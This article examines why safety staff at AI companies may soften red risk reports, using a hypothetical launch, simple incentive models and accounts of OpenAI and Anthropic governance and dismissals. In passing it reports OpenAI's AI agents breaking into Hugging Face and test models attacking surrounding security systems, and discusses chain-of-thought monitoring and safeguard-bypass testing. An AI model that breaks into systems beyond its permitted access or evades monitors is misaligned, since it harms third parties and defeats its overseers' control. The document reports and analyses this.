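# Incentives that discourage AI safety staff from reporting red status

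## What is a red report in an AI company, and who makes it?

Companies that build the most capable AI models employ safety staff to find out how dangerous those models are. These staff test whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they judge whether its safeguards would hold. But their employer also wants to sell the model. If they conclude that a risk is too high, the launch may slip by weeks or months, and their colleagues and managers lose out. Banks and aircraft makers faced the same problem long before AI companies did, because they also employ people to tell the business when to stop.

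Most leading AI companies have written down what they will do when a risk grows too large. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined twelve such policies that companies published after an international summit in Seoul in 2024. Such a policy sets out which dangers the company tests for, how much danger is too much, and what the company will do if that level is reached. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, calls its policy the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has a Responsible Scaling Policy.

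### What the colours oblige a company to do

Project managers in many industries compress a status report into a colour. Applied to the risks of an AI model, the scale works like this:

| Rating | What safety staff state | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is below the agreed limit, and the required tests and safeguards are in place | Carry on |
| Amber | There is a concern | Carry on while someone deals with it |
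| Red | The risk is above the agreed limit, or a required safeguard or test is missing | Stop, or send the decision to someone with more authority |

The important distinction is between amber and red. An amber report leaves the launch date unchanged, but a red report means the people running the launch can no longer decide among themselves how to proceed.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic rates its models in colours, and their own labels do not translate neatly into colours. A report on a model is red when the model has a dangerous capability but lacks the safeguards that capability requires. OpenAI sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level needs them while it is still being developed.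 A Critical rating alone therefore does not make a report red. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, named Astra as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity and set out the stronger safeguards under which OpenAI would release it.

Anthropic loosened its rules in February 2026, when it stopped promising to pause development whenever it thought its models unsafe (Transformer, *The end of voluntary pauses*). Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, still contains a duty to delay, but this applies most clearly only when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. Elsewhere in the policy, the company commits only to "strongly consider" a pause. An Anthropic employee who finds a risk above a threshold can trigger analysis, publication and sometimes an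 outside review, but is much less likely to trigger an automatic pause.

### One model, from test to board paper

Suppose a company plans to launch a model called Larch on 1 March. Under the company's framework, a model that can break into well-defended networks without human help may not ship until safeguards keep ordinary users from using it that way. In early February, a tester tries Larch on twenty practice networks, and it breaks into four of them unaided. Two colleagues then try to get around its safeguards with prompts and succeed in three of fifty attempts. An outside evaluator is due to repeat the exercise but has not started.

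The tester writes up the numbers, and the lead assessor for cyber risk turns them into a rating. She writes "red" because Larch is above the limit and a required test is missing. The head of safety edits her draft. He asks whether the four networks were well defended, since two of them ran old software, and he may be right to ask. The rating can change on the evidence if he persuades her. But if he overrules her because of 1 March, he has softened the report, meaning he has made it milder than its author's judgement. He could also do that without changing the colour, by narrowing the report's scope or holding it back until after the meeting it was written for.

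That meeting is the launch gate, where named people must approve Larch before it can proceed. The head of safety attends with the head of security, a lawyer and the launch manager, whose boss will judge her on whether Larch ships on time. In this company the group only makes a recommendation, and the chief executive decides. He or she has at least three choices: launch, wait for the outside evaluator, or launch with the hacking abilities restricted.

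Someone in the chief executive's office then writes a paper for the board, with perhaps one paragraph on Larch. Passing a concern upward like this is called escalation. The directors see only what several people in turn thought worth passing on, and never the twenty practice networks themselves.

### Who holds these roles at OpenAI and Anthropic

At OpenAI, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient and makes recommendations. Management makes the final decision, as The Decoder reported. These rules come from version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which appears to still be in force. But in August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was redrafting the framework after its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The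 Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May, covers the company's legal duties and keeps the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

OpenAI has since begun requiring a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post the company published on 18 November 2026, describes three stages: research in sealed-off computing environments, use by OpenAI's own employees, and release to outsiders. Safety staff can therefore now report red well before a public launch. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's determinations, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them, so the post leaves open which red reports reach either body.

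It is also unclear who writes the first draft. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. But OpenAI says the team still exists, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

Anthropic has published its reporting process in more detail. In-house experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, and colleagues comment on its gaps and weak points. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then approve the report and decide what happens to the models it covers. They only then send their decision, the report and the comments to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

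The board therefore normally learns of a decision that others have made. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, describes the exception. The board and the Trust must both approve if Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models.

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months rather than with every launch. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves individual decisions to develop or deploy models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the review a model undergoes before Anthropic's own staff use it.

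In February, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer was Jared Kaplan, who is also a co-founder and the chief scientist of the company, as Transformer noted. A bank would not call that a control function, which is a unit that checks the business and is meant to be independent of it. Yet most AI companies have documented less. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk, and the median was 0%, while Anthropic got 75%. In most of the frameworks, they could not tell who had the final decision or a veto. They scored published text rather than practice, before Anthropic rewrote its policy.

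### A rating, a complaint and a disclosure

A red report is routine work. When the lead assessor on Larch files one, she is doing what the company pays her to do, and she isn't accusing anyone.

Suppose instead she finds that a manager deleted the three successful attacks on the safeguards from the results. If she reports him inside the company, she is making a complaint, which alleges that someone broke a rule. Anthropic lets its staff file such reports about its scaling policy anonymously or by name. They can send them to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not answer to that officer, and the board gets a quarterly update. If the complaint is about the officer personally, at least one recipient must be a director. A revised reporting policy that Anthropic (2026) published in March also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

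If she takes the deleted results to a regulator or a newspaper, she is making a disclosure. Her legal protection then depends on what she reveals, to whom, and where she works.

The same facts about Larch could appear in a rating, a complaint and a disclosure, so readers confuse the three. The distinction matters to employees because it may affect whether they are protected from retaliation, which means harm done to them because of a report, such as dismissal or a smaller raise. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy promises this protection in its clause on noncompliance. An assessor who only rates a model red has not alleged noncompliance, and it is hard to tell from the text whether the promise covers her.

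### Why a mild rating can be honest

A report is called a "watermelon", green on the outside and red on the inside, when its summary shows everything on track but the people closest to the work know of a serious problem. This can happen without anyone lying outright, if each person who passes the report upward makes it slightly milder.

Many mild ratings are honest, because the evidence is often unfinished. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on 7 August, that after a few days of tests it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stressed that the assessment was preliminary, and OpenAI had not yet classified the model. It still paused any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security rules. OpenAI made a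 firm designation 25 days later, after more testing. Until then, a careful assessor could have reported amber in good faith. OpenAI's choice of the cautious reading counts against the idea that companies always choose the milder rating, although it made that choice within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in and under unusual scrutiny.

People can also honestly disagree about whether a threshold has been met. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it counts as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if the company observes or expects AI progress to double in speed, with two years' progress in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. If more computing power and better algorithms each normally bring a threefold gain in a year, the normal combined gain is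 3 × 3 = 9-fold, and the gain at double speed is 9 × 9 = 81-fold. To apply this test, someone has to estimate what progress would have been without AI's help and how much of the speed-up AI caused. In February 2026, writing about an earlier version of this threshold, Anthropic admitted that ruling it out took assessments "more subjective than we would like".

By November informed people were interpreting the threshold differently, and an assessor could have defended at least two status colours. On 5 November METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not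 met the threshold, and called that assessment uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus, it told investors it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's overall direction.

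All twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms.

A mistaken red report stops real work. When OpenAI held up training runs in August to bring them up to its new requirements, its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said that however long the fix took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads" (quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). The safeguards also cost money, since OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing load, according to Constantin.

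Anthropic later delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, as a precaution and not in response to any incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial in an industry where only a few months often separate the leading American companies. An assessor who causes such a delay by mistake loses her company a good part of that lead. She may also keep a useful tool from the people who defend networks, and others will probably doubt her next red report more. Everyone can see these effects within weeks, but the harm from a mistaken green may arrive much later or never, and nobody may trace it back to her.

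The size of the consequence can also influence the rating. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped originate the idea behind Anthropic's policy, wrote that its earlier, harder commitments had created pressure to underplay what models could do in internal risk assessments. He had a case to make, since he was explaining why Anthropic had loosened those commitments, but it is still a striking admission from someone in his position. Four pressures can push an assessor who is honestly unsure towards amber: the risk to her career, the launch deadline, the way the company pays her, and the managers who edit her reports.

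## What does a person risk by reporting red?

A simple calculation, using made-up numbers for a hypothetical company, shows how the risk to an assessor's career can push her to report amber instead of red.

Take the lead assessor on Larch again, and assume she is convinced that the model is above the limit. She reports red if

*pL + dV > C*

| Symbol | Meaning | Base case | Value at which the two sides are equal |
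|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that a danger she played down later surfaces and someone traces it to her | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| L | Her loss if that happens | 100 | 120 |
| d | Chance that a red report changes the decision | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| V | Value she puts on changing the decision | 10 | 15 |
| C | Personal cost of being the one who blocked the launch | 8 | 7 |

In the base case the left side is 0.05 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 + 2 = 7, which is less than 8, so she writes amber. The last column shows how far each number would have to move, with the others unchanged, to make her indifferent between the two colours, and none has to move very far.

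Most of the 7 comes from her fear that someone will find out, and only 2 from the hope of changing anything. She cares whether Larch ships, but V measures how much the decision matters to her, so it includes harm to strangers whose networks Larch might break into only to the extent that she cares about it.

Doubt lowers both terms on the left. If she is only 60% sure that Larch is above the limit, p falls to 0.03 and V to 6, and the left side drops to 3 + 1.2 = 4.2. The head of safety's question about old software on two of the practice networks could therefore make her more likely to report amber than any threat would, even if he asked it in good faith.

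This calculation is incomplete. Many assessors would report red on Larch without weighing the consequences, because they think that is their job. Someone who hates signing a statement she doesn't believe also loses something by reporting amber. If that loss is 2, subtracting it from C leaves 6, and she reports red.

Part of C is uncertain. Suppose that if she blocks Larch, she will certainly lose 6 in goodwill and has a 1% chance of losing her job. If she values the job at 200, including any shares she would forfeit, then C = 6 + 0.01 × 200 = 8. A small change in her estimate of the chance of dismissal would therefore change C a lot.

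### A stopped launch cannot prove her right

Suppose she reports red anyway and the chief executive holds Larch back. Nobody uses Larch to attack a hospital that year, which would be true whether or not she was right about the danger. Her colleagues remember the delay but have no evidence that it prevented an attack.

Suppose her colleagues are 60% confident that Larch is dangerous, and that a dangerous Larch would have a 30% chance of causing a serious attack within a year of release. If Larch isn't released, a year without an attack gives them no new evidence, so they should still be 60% confident. If Larch is released and the year passes without an attack, their confidence should fall to (0.6 × 0.7) ÷ (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4), or about 51%. Until something goes wrong, an assessor who reports amber therefore looks a little wiser after each such year. An assessor whose red reports always stop the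 launch never builds up a record of having been right.

People who report red may get credit only if the harm they warned about happens. Months before OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly in testing, according to a letter from members of Congress described by Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The break-in proved them right. Had executives tightened the monitoring and prevented it, colleagues might now remember the two, if at all, as people who slowed down testing. In October OpenAI announced that, in a replay of the episode, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead, which it could measure only because the breach had happened.

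Further testing can sometimes settle the question without anyone being harmed. If the outside evaluator finishes its work on Larch and also breaks into well-defended networks, that confirms the assessor's judgment. But the launch has to wait for that test, and the missing test was one of her reasons for reporting red.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Dismissals are the most visible part of C because employees can read about them in the newspaper. OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The fullest account of the events leading up to the firings is a Wall Street Journal investigation, available in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

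Before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a 2025 paper on the chain of thought, the written reasoning that an AI model produces before it answers, in which people can sometimes spot misbehaviour. Wang was a co-author. In the summer of 2026, staff at several AI companies were discussing new designs that would let a model reason for longer while writing less of its reasoning down. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and had permission to talk to Greenblatt about it. He showed Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

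Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He says he complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to be sure outsiders would not see OpenAI's intellectual property. METR then took on Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the logs, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Wang had signed a letter that called for an international effort to slow AI development.

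On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks OpenAI was investigating the leak. Its security staff called in several employees, including these three, whom they asked to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the Signal chats with him. They found that some of the researchers had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them.

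Accounts differ on why the three were fired. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a guard took his badge and walked him out. According to his post in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, and he got no details and nothing in writing. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reported. Both men also say that OpenAI's leaders cited the disappearing messages. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

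Wang says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI later said it had no problem with the access itself, so it must have objected to something else.

All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reported that in the letter they also denied being the source of The Information's article and said they had followed "the working norms of the time". Greenblatt denies leaking anything to the site.

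OpenAI denies that it retaliated. In a statement published on 9 October, which appears in full in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), its research leaders wrote that the three had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the open letter described. They added that OpenAI does not dismiss people for raising concerns and never has. The company told NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

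None of the accounts describes anyone being dismissed for reporting red. The three had argued against a type of design and for more outside access, and Korbak had worked with an outside evaluator on OpenAI's behalf. The case is evidence of what can happen to safety staff who press their employer hard, but only indirect evidence of what happens to an assessor who rates a model red.

Some facts suggest a pretext. The three report being given reasons that don't match, they say the company put none of them in writing, and all three had been voicing alarm about where AI development was heading. Other facts fit OpenAI's version. It opened the investigation because of a leak, not a safety report, and it questioned other employees too. Korbak had also been criticising the company openly while he worked there. The blogger thezvi, who follows the AI companies closely, quotes an earlier post in which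 Korbak said he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. thezvi also accepts that law and ethics may prevent a company from publishing good reasons for a dismissal.

A more mundane explanation is also possible. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, Balesni has said that part of him wishes it were only "a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

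OpenAI has not said publicly which information it thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or what the further breach of trust was. An outsider would learn more from comparing the three with the other employees OpenAI questioned than from further statements, but it is unclear how OpenAI treated those employees or whether any of them had used Signal in the same way.

On 29 October twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for some of these answers. They sent him eleven sets of questions to answer by 13 November. Constantin reported that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI could fire them for it. They also asked whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies, and asked it to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

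In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Documents from the suit might eventually show how the company handled warnings from its own staff.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced the terms on which it lets outside evaluators work inside the company. The three argue that these terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

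### Two other disputed dismissals at OpenAI

Wang wrote after her dismissal that she and her colleagues were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. The best-known earlier case is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in April 2024.

thezvi's *OpenAI #8* summarises an interview that year in which Aschenbrenner gave his account. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its algorithms and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party. After a major security incident, he shared the memo with the board. He says human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

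OpenAI fired him over an alleged leak. According to The Free Press Journal, he replied that he had only shown three outside researchers a harmless brainstorming document. He has also said that OpenAI cited the security memo as the reason it fired him instead of warning him again. OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure, and it disputed his description of its security.

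If his account is accurate, his case is closer to a red report than the October dismissals are, because he received a warning for escalating a security concern to the board. But the details of that warning come from him, and he gave them soon after his employer fired him.

The case of Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's former vice president for product policy, is even harder to judge from outside. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired her in January, after she opposed a planned "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotic text. She reportedly doubted that the company could keep such material away from teenagers. According to the Journal, OpenAI told her it was firing her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. She called that allegation absolutely false, and OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work. Because the stated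 reason is unrelated to safety, even a full public record of the argument over adult mode would not show whether OpenAI's explanation was true.

### Why a disputed dismissal deters colleagues either way

Showing that a company retaliated requires showing that it would have kept the same person, after the same conduct, if he had never raised a concern. A single case can't show this, because nobody can see what the company would have done otherwise. Public statements don't help much either, because a company would deny retaliating whether or not it had. Similarly, thezvi argues that OpenAI would have expressed support for the three researchers' recommendations whether or not it meant it.

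Comparing fired employees with colleagues who did the same thing could give better evidence of whether a company targets critics. Suppose 40 employees at a company had sent disappearing messages to outsiders, 10 of the 40 were outspoken critics, and the company fired three of those critics and nobody else. If it had picked three of the 40 at random, the chance that all three would be critics is (10 × 9 × 8) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38), or about 1.2%. This would not prove that the company targeted critics, because they might have sent more messages, or more sensitive ones. But it would be much stronger evidence than anything now public about OpenAI.

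An assessor who still works at the company has to decide what to write without such evidence. If she thinks OpenAI punished its critics, she will think she is more likely to lose her own job. She may also think so if she believes OpenAI, because she has then learned that the company will fire safety staff over their dealings with outsiders, under rules that at least one of them thought he was following while he did his job.

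In the Larch example, suppose her estimate of the chance of dismissal rises from 1% to 3%. C then rises from 8 to 6 + 0.03 × 200 = 12, while the left side stays at 7. She would now report red only if p doubled to 0.10 or d rose from 0.2 to 0.7. Her estimate could rise this way even if the company has never retaliated against anyone and doesn't intend to.

Vague grounds for dismissal probably make this worse. Employees who have heard only that a colleague was fired for a "breach of trust" can't tell which messages to avoid, so their safest course is to keep away from outside evaluators and awkward subjects altogether. If they knew exactly which message got the colleague fired, they could avoid sending one like it and go on reporting red. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

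Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang worries that employees will be too scared to tell auditors what is going on. Both have a stake in the claim, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested it. OpenAI's research leaders wrote that spirited and highly critical debates about safety happen there every day.

The publicity could also protect the people who remain. After twenty members of Congress have asked about three dismissals, a manager may hesitate before making a fourth. Dismissal also need not end a career, since skilled AI researchers can find other work, and Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment firm. Both points would lower C, but they may not much reassure an assessor who has a mortgage or whose work visa depends on her employer.

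### How often do people who expose wrongdoing lose their jobs?

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales identified who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% alleged that as a result they had lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered.

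The 82% figure is a poor estimate of the risk of punishment for anyone who reports a problem. It comes from the employees' own allegations and describes a few dozen people at most, since 17% of 216 is about 37 and not all of them were named. More seriously, the sample leaves out people who reported a problem to a manager, saw it fixed and kept their jobs, because there was no public fraud case. People whose employers have already punished them are more likely to appear, because they have less to lose by going public.

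Studying only public cases can greatly overstate the risk of punishment, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 1,000 employees report wrongdoing to their managers, and the companies punish 50 of them, or 5%. Nine of those 50 go public, as do two of the 950 who were not punished. A researcher who sees only the public cases finds that nine out of eleven employees, or 82%, were punished.

Selection can also bias the figure in the other direction. Employees who expected the worst treatment may have kept quiet, which would leave a sample of people who had reason to expect milder treatment. Nobody can tell from the 82% alone how much either effect distorted it.

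The employees in the study helped to reveal alleged wrongdoing by their own companies, some of it criminal. Companies would probably punish a routine red rating less often and less harshly. Boeing's unit members are a closer comparison, because they judged their employer's product as part of their job. Some of them complained of reprisals. No comparable rate exists for AI companies, because nobody outside them knows how many assessors have reported red or what happened to them afterwards.

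### Costs short of dismissal

A manager who resents a red report can punish the assessor without firing her. He can give the next interesting project to someone else, or leave her out of the meeting where the team plans its next model. Each of these decisions can be explained innocently, and she may never learn of the meeting. Because such decisions are hard to detect and, unlike dismissals, don't get into the newspapers, there is very little evidence on how often this happens.

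Some former OpenAI employees have described milder pressure. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left the company in 2024, spoke of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of very advanced AI, and of the communications and lobbying departments' growing influence over what was fit to publish. Fortune (2024) reported his remarks, and OpenAI did not respond to its request for comment. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on preparing for such AI, cited limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving in October 2024. Researchers build their reputations on what they publish, so these restrictions hurt them professionally even if they keep their salary and title. Neither man, however, was describing punishment for a red report.

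A company can also break up a whole team. OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on preventing long-term disaster from advanced AI, disbanded in May 2024 when its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Leike complained publicly that OpenAI had invested too little in that work. The reported end of the Preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes, would be a later example.

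Reorganisations are weak evidence of retaliation. Fast-growing companies reorganise often, and safety staff can spot problems sooner when they work inside the teams that build the models. In July 2024, OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, then the head of Preparedness, to work on AI reasoning, which could as easily have been a promotion as a demotion. Still, when a safety team breaks up, its members may end up with managers whose first concern is shipping products. They also lose the colleagues who would have read their draft reports and backed them in an argument.

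Being left out also changes the sum for the next model. An assessor who no longer attends the planning meetings hears about a new capability late, when the launch date is close and changing course is expensive. Her red report is then less likely to change the decision. If d falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the left side of the sum falls from 7 to 6, so she will write amber even if she would lose only 7 by blocking the launch.

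## How does a launch date change what safety staff report?

A launch date can make the report on Larch milder even if the head of safety never edits the draft. The date limits how many tests the safety staff can run. It also affects how the people at the launch gate interpret an unfinished result, and how much trouble they will be in if they wait.

### Fewer tests give weaker evidence

Suppose the company repairs the safeguards that Larch's testers got around in three of fifty attempts, and now requires that no more than 0.5% of attempts succeed. The testers can make 300 attempts a day, so they can make 3,000 with ten working days left before the launch gate, but only 300 with one.

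Even if no attempt succeeds, the testers can't conclude that none ever will. If the safeguards fail at a true rate of *f*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. By the usual 95% standard, the testers can rule out any failure rate that would give this result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *f*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3,000 attempts without a failure support a failure rate below 0.1%, while 300 support only a rate below 1%.

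| Test result | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Does it support a pass at 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|
| No failures in 300 attempts | 1% | No |
| No failures in 3,000 attempts | 0.1% | Yes |
| Six failures in 3,000 attempts | 0.4% | Yes |

The testers could truthfully write "no failures found" after 300 clean attempts or after 3,000, and a director who reads only those words can't tell how many attempts they made.

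A short test is also more likely to find no failures. If the true failure rate is 0.2%, well within the limit, 300 attempts will produce no failures about 55% of the time, while 3,000 attempts will produce about six on average. Six failures in 3,000 is much better evidence of safety than none in 300, but it looks worse in a board paper with one paragraph on Larch. If the true rate is 0.8%, which is over the limit, 300 attempts will still produce no failures about 9% of the time.

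All of this assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers will do. If the testers wrote 300 prompts and reworded each one nine times, their 3,000 attempts may provide little more evidence than 300 would.

OpenAI published a zero of this kind shortly before it released Astra. In one set of tests, a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. OpenAI reported on 1 September 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. The strength of that evidence depends on the number of tests. After 60 clean tests, the upper bound on the true rate would be 5%, and after 1,000 it would be 0.3%.

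The best-documented case of a launch date shortening safety tests is GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, told the Washington Post that some safety staff felt pressured to rush a new testing protocol to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. The Post also reported that testers did the evaluations in a single week, despite complaints from employees. William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, said on a podcast that he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date.

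OpenAI disputed that it had tested too little. Its spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though she acknowledged the launch had been stressful. A member of the Preparedness team, also anonymous, said a week had been enough to complete the tests. His team had spent the preceding weeks on dry runs and had arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. But he agreed the timing had been "squeezed", and said the team's view afterwards was "Let's not do it again." He had warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results.

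Employees had expected GPT-4o to pass, and none of the Post's sources described a dangerous result that OpenAI ignored. The case is therefore evidence that a launch date can make testing less thorough, but not that OpenAI softened a report of red status.

In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to assess its models. The newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* compared this with the six months that testers had for GPT-4 in 2023, and quoted a current tester who said the company should be getting more cautious, not less. Some researchers inside OpenAI also said it no longer tested rigorously for risks such as models helping with biological weapons. OpenAI said it was still prioritising safety, citing automated tools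 and tests on "near final" versions of its models.

OpenAI's reply is partly convincing. An automated system might make 3,000 attempts in an afternoon, so a shorter testing period doesn't have to reduce *n*. Automation helps less when a biologist has to judge whether a model's advice would work in a laboratory, or when someone has to find out why a test failed. Tests on a near-final version also describe only that version, so if engineers change the model afterwards, its safeguards may fail more often than the results suggest.

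### Who has to prove what

Suppose Larch's testers have time for only 300 attempts. Even with no failures, they can't show that the failure rate is below 0.5%, and they would need at least five failures to show with 95% confidence that it is above. With four or fewer, the result is inconclusive, and the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The lead assessor reports red for lack of evidence if the launch team has to show that Larch is safe, but Larch passes if she has to show that it is dangerous.

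As the launch date approaches, the burden of proof can shift to the safety staff without anyone deciding it should. In January the launch manager might ask whether the tests show that Larch is below the limit. On 27 February she is more likely to ask whether the testers have found anything that should stop the launch. After 300 clean attempts, an honest assessor would answer no to both questions, but only the first answer would give her a reason to delay.

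OpenAI's plan for GPT-4o seems to have put the burden of proof on those looking for danger. According to the Preparedness team member, he and company leaders agreed in April 2024 that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which his team had already tested. An inconclusive result would probably not have counted as alarming. But the plan also made it easier to report red, since OpenAI could have kept its launch date by shipping the earlier version.

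By contrast, in August 2026 the company slowed work on Astra before anyone had shown that the model deserved a Critical rating, because it could not rule one out.

### Conditions that fall due after launch

The people at Larch's launch gate may look for a compromise, such as letting Larch ship on 1 March on condition that the outside evaluator finishes its test by 1 April. This would turn a red report into an amber one.

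Requiring the test after the launch is weaker than requiring it before. Before the launch, Larch can't go on the market without the test, so the launch manager has a strong reason to help the evaluator finish. After the launch she no longer has that reason, and if the test goes badly, someone must persuade the chief executive to withdraw a product that customers already use. A post-launch condition can still be sensible if a month's exposure would do little harm. It is safer if the company agrees in advance to switch Larch off on 1 April unless the evaluator has finished and found nothing serious.

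Someone also has to check that the company met the condition. METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

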